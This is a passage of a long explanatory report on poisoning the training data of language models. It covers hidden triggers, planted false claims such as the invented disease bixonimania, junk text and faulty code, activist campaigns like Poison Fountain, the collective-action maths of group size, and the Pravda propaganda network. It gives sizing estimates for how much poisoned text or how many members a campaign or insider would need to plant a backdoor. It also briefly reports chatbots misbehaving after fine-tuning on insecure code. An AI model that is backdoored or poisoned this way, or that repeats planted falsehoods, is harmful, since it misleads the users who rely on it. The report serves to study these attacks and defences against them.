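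The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models. These benchmarks cover so many subjects that a model can give wrong answers on one without losing many points. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for fine-tuning: poisoned examples hardly changed scores, even on medical benchmarks. A developer who relies on benchmark scores could easily miss a planted claim.

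Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical terms, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check flags any answer that claims a relationship the graph does not contain. According to the *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* review, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

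This check stops bad answers from reaching users but doesn't change the poisoned model. It also needs a reliable database of the subject. Medicine has several, but no database could settle whether Boeing makes better planes than Airbus.

### Claims about things that do not exist

An invented disease should be among the easiest false claims to plant, because there is no accurate writing about it to compete with. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented one called bixonimania, whose symptoms included sore, itchy eyes. In early 2024, her team posted two fake studies of it online, with a made-up author and notes saying the work was invented. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that then presented the disease as real.

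The first of these answers almost certainly came from retrieval. Legal Insurrection's blog post *Bixonimania* (2026) says that chatbots were describing the disease within weeks, which is too soon for pretraining. The source of later answers is less clear. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* suggests that several chatbots were still giving the diagnosis the year before the article appeared. By then, newer models could have learned about bixonimania in training, and no published test seems to have queried them with search switched off.

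Whichever explanation is right, the case shows how little text it takes to plant a false claim about an invented subject. For a while, two papers were almost everything available on bixonimania. The same number would not outweigh the medical literature on a real eye disease. As with the rabies hoax, later crawls will also collect the articles exposing this one.

The notes in the fake papers did not stop the chatbots, and similar warnings may not do much in training either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on documents that presented invented facts as true. In one test, they began each document with a notice saying somebody had inserted the document to make a model believe something false. When asked directly, the models recognised the documents as false, but training on them still changed what the models said about the invented facts. The notice helped only with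 the most outlandish facts and had no effect on plausible ones.

A satirical website that labels its stories as jokes could therefore still mislead a model, especially if the jokes are believable. A label may help when the claim is as outlandish as orange whales. The experiment shows what models can learn from such text, but not how much of it a pretraining corpus would have to contain to have the same effect, because fine-tuning concentrates the false documents in a small dataset.

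### From small models to large ones

The lowest rate that both Graf and colleagues and Alber and colleagues report is 0.001%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that rate would require

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 150,000,000 poisoned tokens.

This is about 360 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document trigger experiment. At 50 tokens per comment, it equals three million comments in the finished corpus, and a group would have to post far more than that because each comment is unlikely to be included.

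Alber and colleagues made a similar calculation for Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. TechSpot quotes their estimate that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. At the same rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 300,000 articles. Writing them would still be cheap, but that cost doesn't include getting them into the corpus, which is much harder.

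Both calculations assume that larger models need the same rate as small ones. The brand experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Its models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model saw more poison at the same rate. We can therefore compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at very different rates:

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift before post-training |
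|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

When the amount of poison was similar, a tenfold difference in the poisoning rate hardly changed the result. If the amount matters rather than the rate, the 520,000 tokens that moved the largest model by 11 points might have the same effect in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The estimate of 150 million tokens would then be almost 300 times too high.

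The larger corpora were used to train larger models, which weakens the comparison. Dilution might have weakened the poison while the larger models made up for it by learning faster. Gu and colleagues' formula predicts roughly this balance when model and corpus grow together. Many commercial developers now train on far more than 40 tokens per parameter, so dilution would outweigh the faster learning and attackers would need more poison.

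The amount of text needed also depends on how much text contradicts the false claim. A larger crawl includes more pages with the bridge's correct opening year, so planting a wrong year would take more text, though not necessarily in proportion to the corpus. For an invented bridge, the amount might hardly grow at all. The 150-million figure is therefore more plausible for a claim about a popular subject than for one about an obscure or invented subject, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of claim in corpora of different sizes.

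Tests on small models can also miss a danger. If a model learns almost nothing about a fact until it reaches a certain size, a developer who tries the poison on a small model may see no effect and wrongly conclude that a large one is safe. Gu and colleagues give this warning about testing training data in general. Post-training could cause the opposite mistake, overestimating the danger, since a large model may absorb a claim in pretraining but show little sign of it by the time it is released.

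## How much bad text makes a model worse overall

Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models worse at everything. Researchers have studied this kind of damage by mixing measured amounts of junk into pretraining data. They usually report the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.69 means perplexity has doubled.

In most of these experiments, a few percent of meaningless text did little harm. Researchers know much less about the effect of code with subtle mistakes, which makes up about half of what Poison Fountain serves.

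### Random noise

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web pages with random tokens added. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was. The researchers also used the models to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. Average accuracy was 71.3% with 20% noise and 71.2% without any.

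They think the effect is small because random tokens look nothing like normal text. A model can detect nonsense from the preceding tokens, so what it learns there hardly affects its predictions on other text. Their training settings probably also kept the effect small. The models trained on the same 8 billion tokens about 25 times, so they missed little clean text because of the noise.

Measuring only loss can understate the damage. When the researchers drew the random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary, the loss was lower than with ordinary noise, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 points in one of two classification set-ups.

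Noise does more harm if a model cannot recognise it. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, also trained 124-million-parameter copies of GPT-2, but they corrupted the tokens the model had to predict. With half of those tokens wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, even though the model saw as much correct text as before. Perplexity therefore doubled, from about 18 to 36, although Peng and Jin call the increase in loss modest.

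Most of that increase may come from the model adjusting its probabilities to allow for random tokens. If half the tokens in its training data are random, it has to halve the probability it gives to each correct one, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. The measured increase was 0.72, so the model may have learned the language almost as well as it would have from clean text. At the two highest noise levels, training was unstable and failed until the researchers made the batches larger, by a factor of twelve at the highest level.

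In both experiments the models had plenty of clean text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the length of training fixed and replaced some passages with random tokens, so the models saw less real text as the noise increased. When a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the last word of a passage, its perplexity (lower is better) was 113.7 without noise, 130.0 with 5% noise and 159.7 with 15%. A 160-million-parameter model got no worse with 10% noise, but its perplexity almost doubled with 50%.

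This is the worst result for a small share of noise, and the missing text may not explain all of it. However, the larger model trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. A fully trained model might be less sensitive to noise.

Guo and colleagues also reduced the damage with a small amount of extra training. Before pretraining, they trained the model on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences that looked like noise but contained patterns. After pretraining with 15% noise, this model had a perplexity of 94.2, lower than that of the ordinary model trained on clean text.

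### What a given share of noise costs

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, fitted a formula for the loss of a model trained on partly corrupted data:

loss = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of samples left clean. The other letters are constants. The researchers trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and corrupted up to half the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones.

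The estimates were about 0.395 for β and 0.389 for γ. Because the two are almost equal, corrupting half the samples did about as much harm as removing them, which means a corrupted sample added roughly nothing to the model but did no further damage.

If the formula holds for large models, replacing 1% of a corpus with noise would be like making the corpus 1% smaller. The part of the loss that depends on data would rise by about 0.4%. A developer with spare clean text could add it to make up the difference, but would still waste computing power on the noise.

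### Bad text that resembles good text

Scrambled sentences are harder for a model to ignore than random characters, because they contain real words. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested both in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They started with about 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text and added either strings of made-up words or more web pages with their words in random order. The scrambled pages amounted to as much as eight times the original text.

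The junk made their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, clearly worse. Larger models caught up if they trained for long enough. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with scrambled pages eventually did better than the model trained without them. The exception was the model trained with the largest amount of scrambled text, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. The researchers suggest that scrambled pages still carry some information. If "France" and "Paris" appear on the same page, a model can learn that they are connected even when the sentences make no sense.

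Developers still have reason to filter their training data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would work better than using one standard set of filters only at about 10^30 calculations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, and ten times the amount one forecast gives for 2030. Until training runs reach that size, junk takes up computing power that a developer could use on better text.

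Junk that resembles facts can also reduce how much real knowledge a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), seven eighths of the training data was junk. When the junk resembled random facts, the models stored much less of the useful knowledge unless they trained for far longer. Adding a marker similar to a website name at the start of the good documents reduced the damage, because the models learned which source to memorize. With the marker, models that saw the useful facts 300 times stored about as much as models trained without junk that saw them 100 times.

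No activist group could supply seven eighths of a large corpus, but the result shows why invented facts might do more harm per page than gibberish. Mohri and colleagues also expect false text that looks like good text to be harmful, though they did not train a model on any. They checked how often Common Crawl pages contradict the correct answers to exam questions in four subjects. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported each answer and 0.14 contradicted it. A group trying to spread falsehoods about everything would face a similar majority of accurate pages in most well-covered subjects.

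### Faulty code

Nobody appears to have published a test of a model trained on Poison Fountain's text or code, or a pretraining experiment measuring the effect of different shares of faulty code. We can therefore only guess how much harm the campaign's main product could do.

The available studies look at models already trained on ordinary code, including its bugs. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that when models completed bug-prone code, they were almost as likely to write the buggy version as the correct one. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compares models' output with their training data. The data contained more fixed versions than buggy ones overall, but the models still wrote the buggy version more often, especially when the data contained only the bug.

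These results suggest that models pick up bugs from training data, but they do not show how many additional bugs would make a model noticeably worse. The bugs in *Model See, Model Do?* were mistakes that had got past a project's tests, and perhaps its reviewers, so they may be harder to avoid than deliberately planted ones. When the researchers measured probabilities instead of looking at what the models wrote, the models assigned higher probabilities to the fixed versions.

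Faulty code probably does more harm than the same amount of random noise. A model cannot easily predict from the start of a program that a mistake is coming, so it cannot learn to treat the program as a separate kind of text. But Krestnikov's experiments with maths problems suggest that models tend to learn the correct answers when the mistakes are varied. If Poison Fountain's bugs are all different, a model should usually still learn to write correct code. If the same few bugs recur in thousands of programs, a model might learn those, which would be closer to planting a false claim than to degrading the model overall.

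### Junk at the end of training

The best-known evidence for overall degradation comes from a different stage of training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four finished chatbots with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained them further on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk was short posts with many likes, replies and reposts, and the comparison set was long posts that nobody had reacted to. For the second, an OpenAI model classified posts by quality, marking sensational or superficial ones as junk.

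The table shows the percentage of hard school science questions that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got right when told to reason step by step. It scored 77.2% before the extra training.

| Share of junk in the extra training | Junk = short, popular posts | Junk = posts rated low quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
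| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

The model trained only on popular posts scored about 15 points lower than the one trained on long, unpopular posts. When popular posts made up 20% of the mix, the score fell by less than one point. Posts rated low quality did not lower the score on this test until they made up more than 80% of the extra training data.

Much of the damage seems to be a tendency to answer without reasoning first. After training on popular posts, the model skipped reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers. When a stronger model repeatedly pointed out the faults in its answers, the trained model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model, though it was less able to correct itself without that help.

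Clean data repaired only part of the damage. The researchers tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text and up to 50,000 example answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best result was still 17.3 points below the original model's score on the science questions.

The extra training used only about 1.2 million tokens, compared with the trillions Llama 3 had already been trained on. The posts had such a large effect because they came almost last in training and weren't mixed with other text. They would have far less influence if they were scattered through a pretraining corpus. The experiment is more relevant to developers who keep a model up to date by training it on recent web pages, especially if they filter those pages less carefully than the original corpus.

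Fine-tuning on a small set of example answers can have an even stronger effect. Training on insecure code has made some chatbots behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite the moderation systems meant to protect them. But activists' web pages do not normally end up in fine-tuning datasets.

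### Text written by other models

Activists can use language models to produce text in bulk, which could contribute to model collapse, where errors build up as each new model trains on the output of the one before. Researchers have mostly studied model collapse as an accidental result of machine-written text spreading online.

Model collapse depends on whether the original human text stays in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) trained a series of models with 9 million and 125 million parameters on short stories. Quality fell when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed high when the output was added to it. Activists cannot delete a developer's older crawls, so they can only add text.

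Developers can also reduce the share of machine-written text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes using a detector's scores to decide which samples to train on more often. This prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. When the training pool was half human and half machine-written, these models performed better than ones trained on the human text alone.

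Machine-written text does not in itself make a model worse. K2-Horizon's developers deliberately used about 10 trillion tokens of it. A campaign that publishes fluent machine-written articles might even help a developer, unless the articles are false.

### A terabyte a day

Poison Fountain's goal of serving a terabyte per day by the end of 2026 sounds large even next to a commercial corpus. A token of English takes up about four bytes, so a terabyte would contain

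1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 4 = 250 billion tokens.

At that rate, the campaign would serve as much text as a 15-trillion-token corpus contains in

15,000 billion ÷ 250 billion = 60 days.

This would matter only if all the text were different and a developer's crawler saved and kept it. If ten companies' crawlers download the same page, the servers send it ten times, but each company gets only one copy. Some of the traffic is also page code that developers remove when they extract the text.

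A crawler would also have to take a very large amount of text from a few websites. A terabyte a day is about 91 trillion tokens a year, more than a third of the 240 trillion that Li and colleagues extracted from everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found only 14 of the campaign's documents in half a year of Common Crawl. A company's own crawler would collect far less than a terabyte a day if it limited the number of pages it took from each website.

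Filtering greatly increases the amount of text the campaign would need. For its prose to make up 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, 150 billion tokens would have to pass the filters. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' test, FineWeb's filters kept 13% of the campaign's prose documents and DCLM's kept 0.1%. If the same shares apply to tokens, crawlers would have to save about 4.6 terabytes of poison for FineWeb or 600 terabytes for DCLM. At a terabyte a day, with every page saved, that would take about five days for FineWeb and more than a year and a half for DCLM. Removing near-copies would increase these amounts and times if the pages resemble one another.

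Even then, the campaign's text would make up only 1% of the training corpus. If that text did no more harm than random noise, it would make the model worse by about as much as shrinking the corpus by 1%.

### Doing without fresh web text

Developers could also avoid much of the poison by relying less on new crawls. The DCLM corpus contains 3.8 trillion tokens from before 2023, years before Poison Fountain began. Earlier research that Mohri and colleagues cite found that repeating data brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Four passes over DCLM would give a developer

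3.8 trillion × 4 = 15.2 trillion tokens

without a single new web page. The result would be somewhat worse than 15.2 trillion different tokens of the same quality, and the model would know nothing about later events. A chatbot can look up recent news through retrieval, but that exposes it to hoaxes like the rabies story.

For newer text, a developer can buy licences from publishers and other owners of large archives. This text costs more than crawled pages, but an outsider cannot add to it just by putting up a website. The developer can also use models to produce synthetic text by rephrasing old pages or writing new exercises.

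Developers can also train a model on mathematics and programming tasks with answers that a computer can check. The software rewards the model if its answer is right or its program passes the tests. This training could correct some of the habits the model picked up from faulty code. For example, a program that leaves the last item out of a total would fail a suitable test, so the model would learn to avoid that mistake. But a security flaw might remain if no test checked for it.

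None of these sources fully replaces the web, which has the newest information and the widest range of subjects. But they limit what a campaign could achieve, because developers could use less newly crawled text if it became bad enough to make models worse.

### What poison costs even when it fails

Developers have to download and filter poisoned text even if none of it reaches the finished corpus. Guo and colleagues point out that thorough cleaning takes too much computing power to apply to the whole web, so developers use quick filters that make mistakes.

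Filtering out good text by mistake could hurt a model more than the noise itself. Suppose 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, or 15 billion tokens, is meaningless text, and a new filter catches all of it but also rejects 1% of the good text. The developer loses about 150 billion good tokens to remove 15 billion bad ones. If noise is merely worthless, as Subramanyam and colleagues' results suggest, it would be better to leave it in.

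The developer may not be able to take that risk, because a page that looks like harmless nonsense could contain a trigger. Souly and colleagues planted one with only 420,000 poisoned tokens, compared with the 15 billion in this example. A campaign meant only to degrade models could therefore push developers into stricter filtering by making them worry about hidden triggers.

Stricter filters remove some kinds of good text more than others. Guo and colleagues warn that automatic filters can mistake rare but useful documents for low-quality ones. These filters might remove text in unusual dialects, old forum posts about obscure machines and other pages that have few substitutes. Blocking whole websites also excludes good text. If a gardening site with twenty years of advice joins Poison Fountain and a company blocks it, the company avoids the faulty code but also misses any new gardening advice.

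## How large a group would have to be

A group's influence on a model depends on how much of the training data its members write, which the number of members only roughly indicates. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out what share of the data a group needs. They had gig workers in mind, such as freelancers on a platform that uses a model to sort their profiles. A few hundred freelancers who all alter their profiles in the same way might change the model, though one alone cannot.

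### The share of the data a group needs

In the theory, each person supplies one piece of data, such as a résumé. A company uses all the data to train a classifier, a model that assigns labels. The group makes up a share α of the people. Its members add a signal to their text, such as an unusual symbol, and attach the label they want the classifier to learn. Success, S, is the probability that the trained classifier assigns that label to an ordinary person's text after the signal is added.

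If the company trains the best possible classifier for its data, the group can count on at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

ξ is the share of ordinary texts that already contain the signal. Δ measures how strongly those texts favour a different label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the group's label, so it cannot exceed 1. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simpler version without Δ, which amounts to assuming the strongest competition, Δ = 1.

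Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, and *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound with a term ε for that shortfall. It replaces Δ with ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε). When Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, this increases the amount subtracted from 1 in the bound by a quarter. Hardt and colleagues had corrected their own treatment of ε in 2024.

The formula is easier to read in numbers of documents. If the group supplies n texts with the signal and m other texts also contain it, the first formula becomes

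S ≥ 1 − (m / n) × Δ

If Δ is 1 and the group wants to be sure of 90% success, it needs ten times as many texts with the signal as everybody else has. That means 100,000 texts for a phrase that appears in 10,000 ordinary texts, but only 100 for one that appears in ten.

The formula no longer includes the size of the whole dataset, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results for rare triggers. Dataset size still matters when the target is a common phrase or a well-known fact, because m then grows with the dataset.

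The theory doesn't help find the minimum for a signal that nobody else uses. In that case, m is zero and a single text would guarantee success under the formula, but 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The formula assumes that a company learns everything it could from its data, whereas real training needs repetition.

Hardt and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be to push a model into any state it chooses, which is closer to overall degradation. For simple models, it is enough to have a share of

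α = G / (G + H)

where G is how strongly ordinary data pulls the model away from the chosen state, and H is how strongly the group's data pulls the other way. States that look nearly ideal on ordinary data are easier to reach, so a group that wants a bad model generally needs a larger share. The proof applies to models with a simple bowl-shaped loss, which language models do not have. For more complicated models, the researchers assume that the group can see the model and change its data at every training step. People who publish web pages cannot do that.

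### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their ideas on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes.

When members changed both the text and the label, they consistently controlled the result by altering fewer than 125 training résumés, well under 0.5% of the set. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or 1% to 5% of the whole set, depending on the label. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the label first. Longer training helped the group, as did replacing some of the other labels with random ones, which weakened the patterns competing with the group's signal.

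Someone who writes a web page controls both a trigger and the text after it, so a backdoor resembles the easier version of this task. The percentage is still a poor guide to pretraining, because 0.5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 75 billion tokens. The number of poisoned examples is more useful, and fewer than 125 résumés is in the same range as the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo.

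### What a thousand members could publish

Suppose 1,000 members each publish ten pages a month, and a crawler saves every page. Suppose also that 5.5% of the pages pass curation, as in Graf and colleagues' test with planted comments, and that each page has 500 tokens. In a year, the group would produce

1,000 × 10 × 12 = 120,000 pages

120,000 × 0.055 = 6,600 pages in the corpus

6,600 × 500 = 3.3 million tokens.

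The group's text would contain almost eight times the 420,000 tokens used in the 250-document trigger experiment. It would be about 2% of the 150 million tokens needed to plant a false claim at a rate of 0.001% in a 15-trillion-token corpus. Degrading the model overall by making 1% of that corpus junk would take 150 billion tokens, and the group would have about 0.002% of them.

The table shows how many members each aim would take if they had one year, and how the answer changes with the assumptions.

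| Change to the assumptions | Members for a trigger | Members for a false claim | Members for 1% junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 45,000 | 45 million |
| 13% of pages pass, like Poison Fountain's prose in FineWeb's pipeline | 54 | 19,000 | 19 million |
| 0.1% pass, like the same prose in DCLM's pipeline | 7,000 | 2.5 million | 2.5 billion |
| Only one member in ten publishes anything | 1,300 | 450,000 | 450 million |
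| Pages are as short as a 50-token comment | 1,300 | 450,000 | 450 million |
| Each member publishes 100 pages a month | 13 | 4,500 | 4.5 million |
| The corpus has 30 trillion tokens | 130 | 91,000 | 91 million |

The required group size depends most on the developer's choice of filters, which the group does not control. If the crawler saved only one page in ten, every number in the table would be ten times higher. Removing duplicates could raise the numbers much further if members copy one another's pages.

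The figures in the trigger column are based on the assumption that the amount of text matters. If the number of documents matters instead, 38 members would be enough under the original assumptions. The figures in the false-claim column are even less certain, because they are based on the assumption that the poison rate matters. Graf and colleagues shifted the brand preference of their largest model with 520,000 tokens. If the same number of tokens would have that effect in a much larger corpus, about 160 members could supply them.

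All these numbers describe getting text into a corpus, and the effect on a finished chatbot could be much smaller, especially after post-training.

The group size needed for a false claim, 45,000 members, happens to match the membership of r/poisonai in June 2026, though only a small fraction of those members seem to have posted the rabies hoax.

### What members gain by working together

If a thousand people each invented their own falsehood, each falsehood would appear on only six or seven pages in the corpus under the assumptions above. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that such varied errors have little effect. The group can avoid this problem by agreeing on one message.

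A group can also publish from many places. A developer can quickly block one website, but has more trouble blocking a thousand sites that seem unrelated and mostly carry normal material. Readers may also trust a claim more if it seems to come from several independent sources, and they and other websites may then repeat it.

A group can be smaller if it keeps its pages online for longer. A page that one crawl misses may turn up in the next, and a corpus like FineWeb can include the same page repeatedly. If a developer keeps its older crawls, a five-year campaign needs roughly a fifth as many members as a one-year campaign. For a false claim about a popular subject, new crawls also add more correct pages, which offset some of that gain.

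### What coordination costs

Members have to follow the plan accurately. Karan, Vincent and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members making innocent mistakes, such as using the wrong symbol or misplacing it. In some cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions, so the mistakes seem to have done active harm. According to the researchers' formula, the damage is worst when members use the right signal with the wrong label. They note that infiltrators could cause the same problem on purpose.

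Separate groups can interfere with each other without knowing it. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, had two groups plant different signals in the résumés. Groups that succeeded almost every time when acting alone could fall to a success rate of nearly 25% when both acted at once. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to any number of groups. In their formula, another group's data can help or hurt, depending on whether it links the signal to the same label. Two campaigns to change the bridge's year would hurt each other unless they happened to choose the same wrong year, which would help both.

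These extensions cover classifiers and recommendation systems, not models that write text. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues also left out groups, such as Poison Fountain, that want a system to work badly for everyone.

Poison Fountain avoids most mistakes by supplying the text itself, but this gives developers samples they can use to build a filter. r/poisonai has a similar problem, because anyone who reads the community's posts can see which false stories its members are promoting. A secret group would give away less, but it would struggle to recruit a thousand people, and one defector could expose it.

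People also have little personal reason to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt an older argument from economics about free riders, people who enjoy the results of a group's work without contributing. Suppose joining costs a person c, success is worth S, and somebody who stays out still gets a share γ of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

If c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, S has to exceed 0.2. If they get 95% of it, S would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because S is a probability. Freelancers can keep some of the benefit to themselves, since only people who use the signal get the better label. But if poisoning slowed AI down, everyone who wanted that would benefit equally, so γ would be 1 and no value of S would make joining worthwhile on selfish grounds. A poisoning campaign therefore has to rely on its members' conviction or enjoyment, and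 enjoyment may be part of r/poisonai's appeal.

*A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* argues that using data as leverage over AI companies is getting easier. Cheaper tools would lower c, but they would not stop free riding.

Members also get little feedback. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues point out that a group's ability to measure its results affects whether it can continue or change its tactics. A retrieval hoax can show results within days. A group that targets pretraining has to wait for a new model, and even then it cannot tell what effect its own pages had.

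### How automation changes the count

The theory assumes each person supplies one piece of data, but one person can publish any number of pages on the web. The thousand members' 120,000 pages would cost less than $300 at the price Alber and colleagues estimated for machine-written articles. The five people reportedly behind Poison Fountain hope to serve more than 4,000 times as much text in a day as the thousand members would publish in a year.

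The number of members is a poor guide to how much text a group can produce, since five people with a server can produce far more than 45,000 Reddit users who mostly read. Extra members are more useful for supplying what a program cannot easily copy, such as websites with years of ordinary content and accounts with a real history. An operator can buy or fake some of these, but that costs more than generating text.

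Real members may also bring knowledge. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) found that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share of the data. Members can pool their data to estimate what would work, and a larger group makes better estimates. Invented members would add nothing to those estimates. The paper concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, because the same share of a larger platform is more people. The advantage of real members probably matters less on the open web, where anyone can study a published corpus without recruiting others.

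### People inside the companies

For planting a hidden trigger, one insider with access to the training data could matter more than a thousand outsiders. An insider who could add documents directly to a finished corpus would bypass crawlers and filters, and so would need only 250 documents. At a survival rate of 5.5%, outsiders would have to publish about 4,500 pages to get that many into the corpus. An insider with access to fine-tuning data might need fewer than 100 examples.

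Inside access helps much less with degrading a model overall. The insider would still need 150 billion tokens to make up 1% of a large corpus, and colleagues would probably notice an addition of that size. An insider can also tell outsiders how the company filters its data, although Poison Fountain's published method does not require that information.

*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to what employees of AI laboratories could do collectively. Its examples are constructive, such as designing algorithms that align a company's interests with those of an organised group. Secret sabotage would be riskier for an employee than for an anonymous website owner, because a company can record who changes its training data and require a colleague to approve each change.

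## Propaganda and marketing campaigns traced in AI systems

Some governments and companies also publish text to influence AI systems, with more money than activist groups and often over longer periods. Researchers have measured several of these campaigns, and their results are the best available evidence of how sustained publishing affects AI systems outside a laboratory.

### The Pravda network

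The best-studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites designed to look like independent news outlets. The name is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the older website Pravda.ru. Its operators do no reporting and instead repost material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network had 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and had spread 207 provably false claims. In *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, links the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

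The commonly cited figure of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Its researchers counted about 20,000 articles every 48 hours in a sample of the sites and extrapolated to a full year. The sample left out some of the busiest sites, so the true number is probably higher. By comparison, a thousand activists each publishing ten pages a month would produce 120,000 pages a year, one-thirtieth of the estimate.

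Few people read these articles. According to NewsGuard, one of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels average 43 followers each.

The Pravda network's articles may be meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda so that language models will absorb and repeat it. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, described such a plan at a meeting there in January 2025, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard does not say that he runs it.

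Chatbots cannot have been the original audience, because the network started in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The millions of unread articles may also have a more ordinary explanation, such as a contractor who is paid by volume. The American Sunlight Project's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. AI systems are probably one of the intended audiences by now, but that doesn't show that the plan works.

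### What Common Crawl has stored

In April 2026, DFRLab published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl. The researchers used the page directory of the Pravda network's main English-language site to estimate how much the site had published, then queried Common Crawl to see how much of that material was stored there. The whole archive contained 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though the site itself had grown much faster than that. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the site as more valuable.

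One possible reason is that other websites were linking to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited the network's pages as sources. These citations also give the network's claims another way into training data, because text in a Wikipedia article is much more likely to survive filtering than the page it came from.

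DFRLab concludes that the stored pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The numbers do not justify that much confidence. At 500 tokens a page, the English articles would amount to

40,000 × 500 = 20 million tokens

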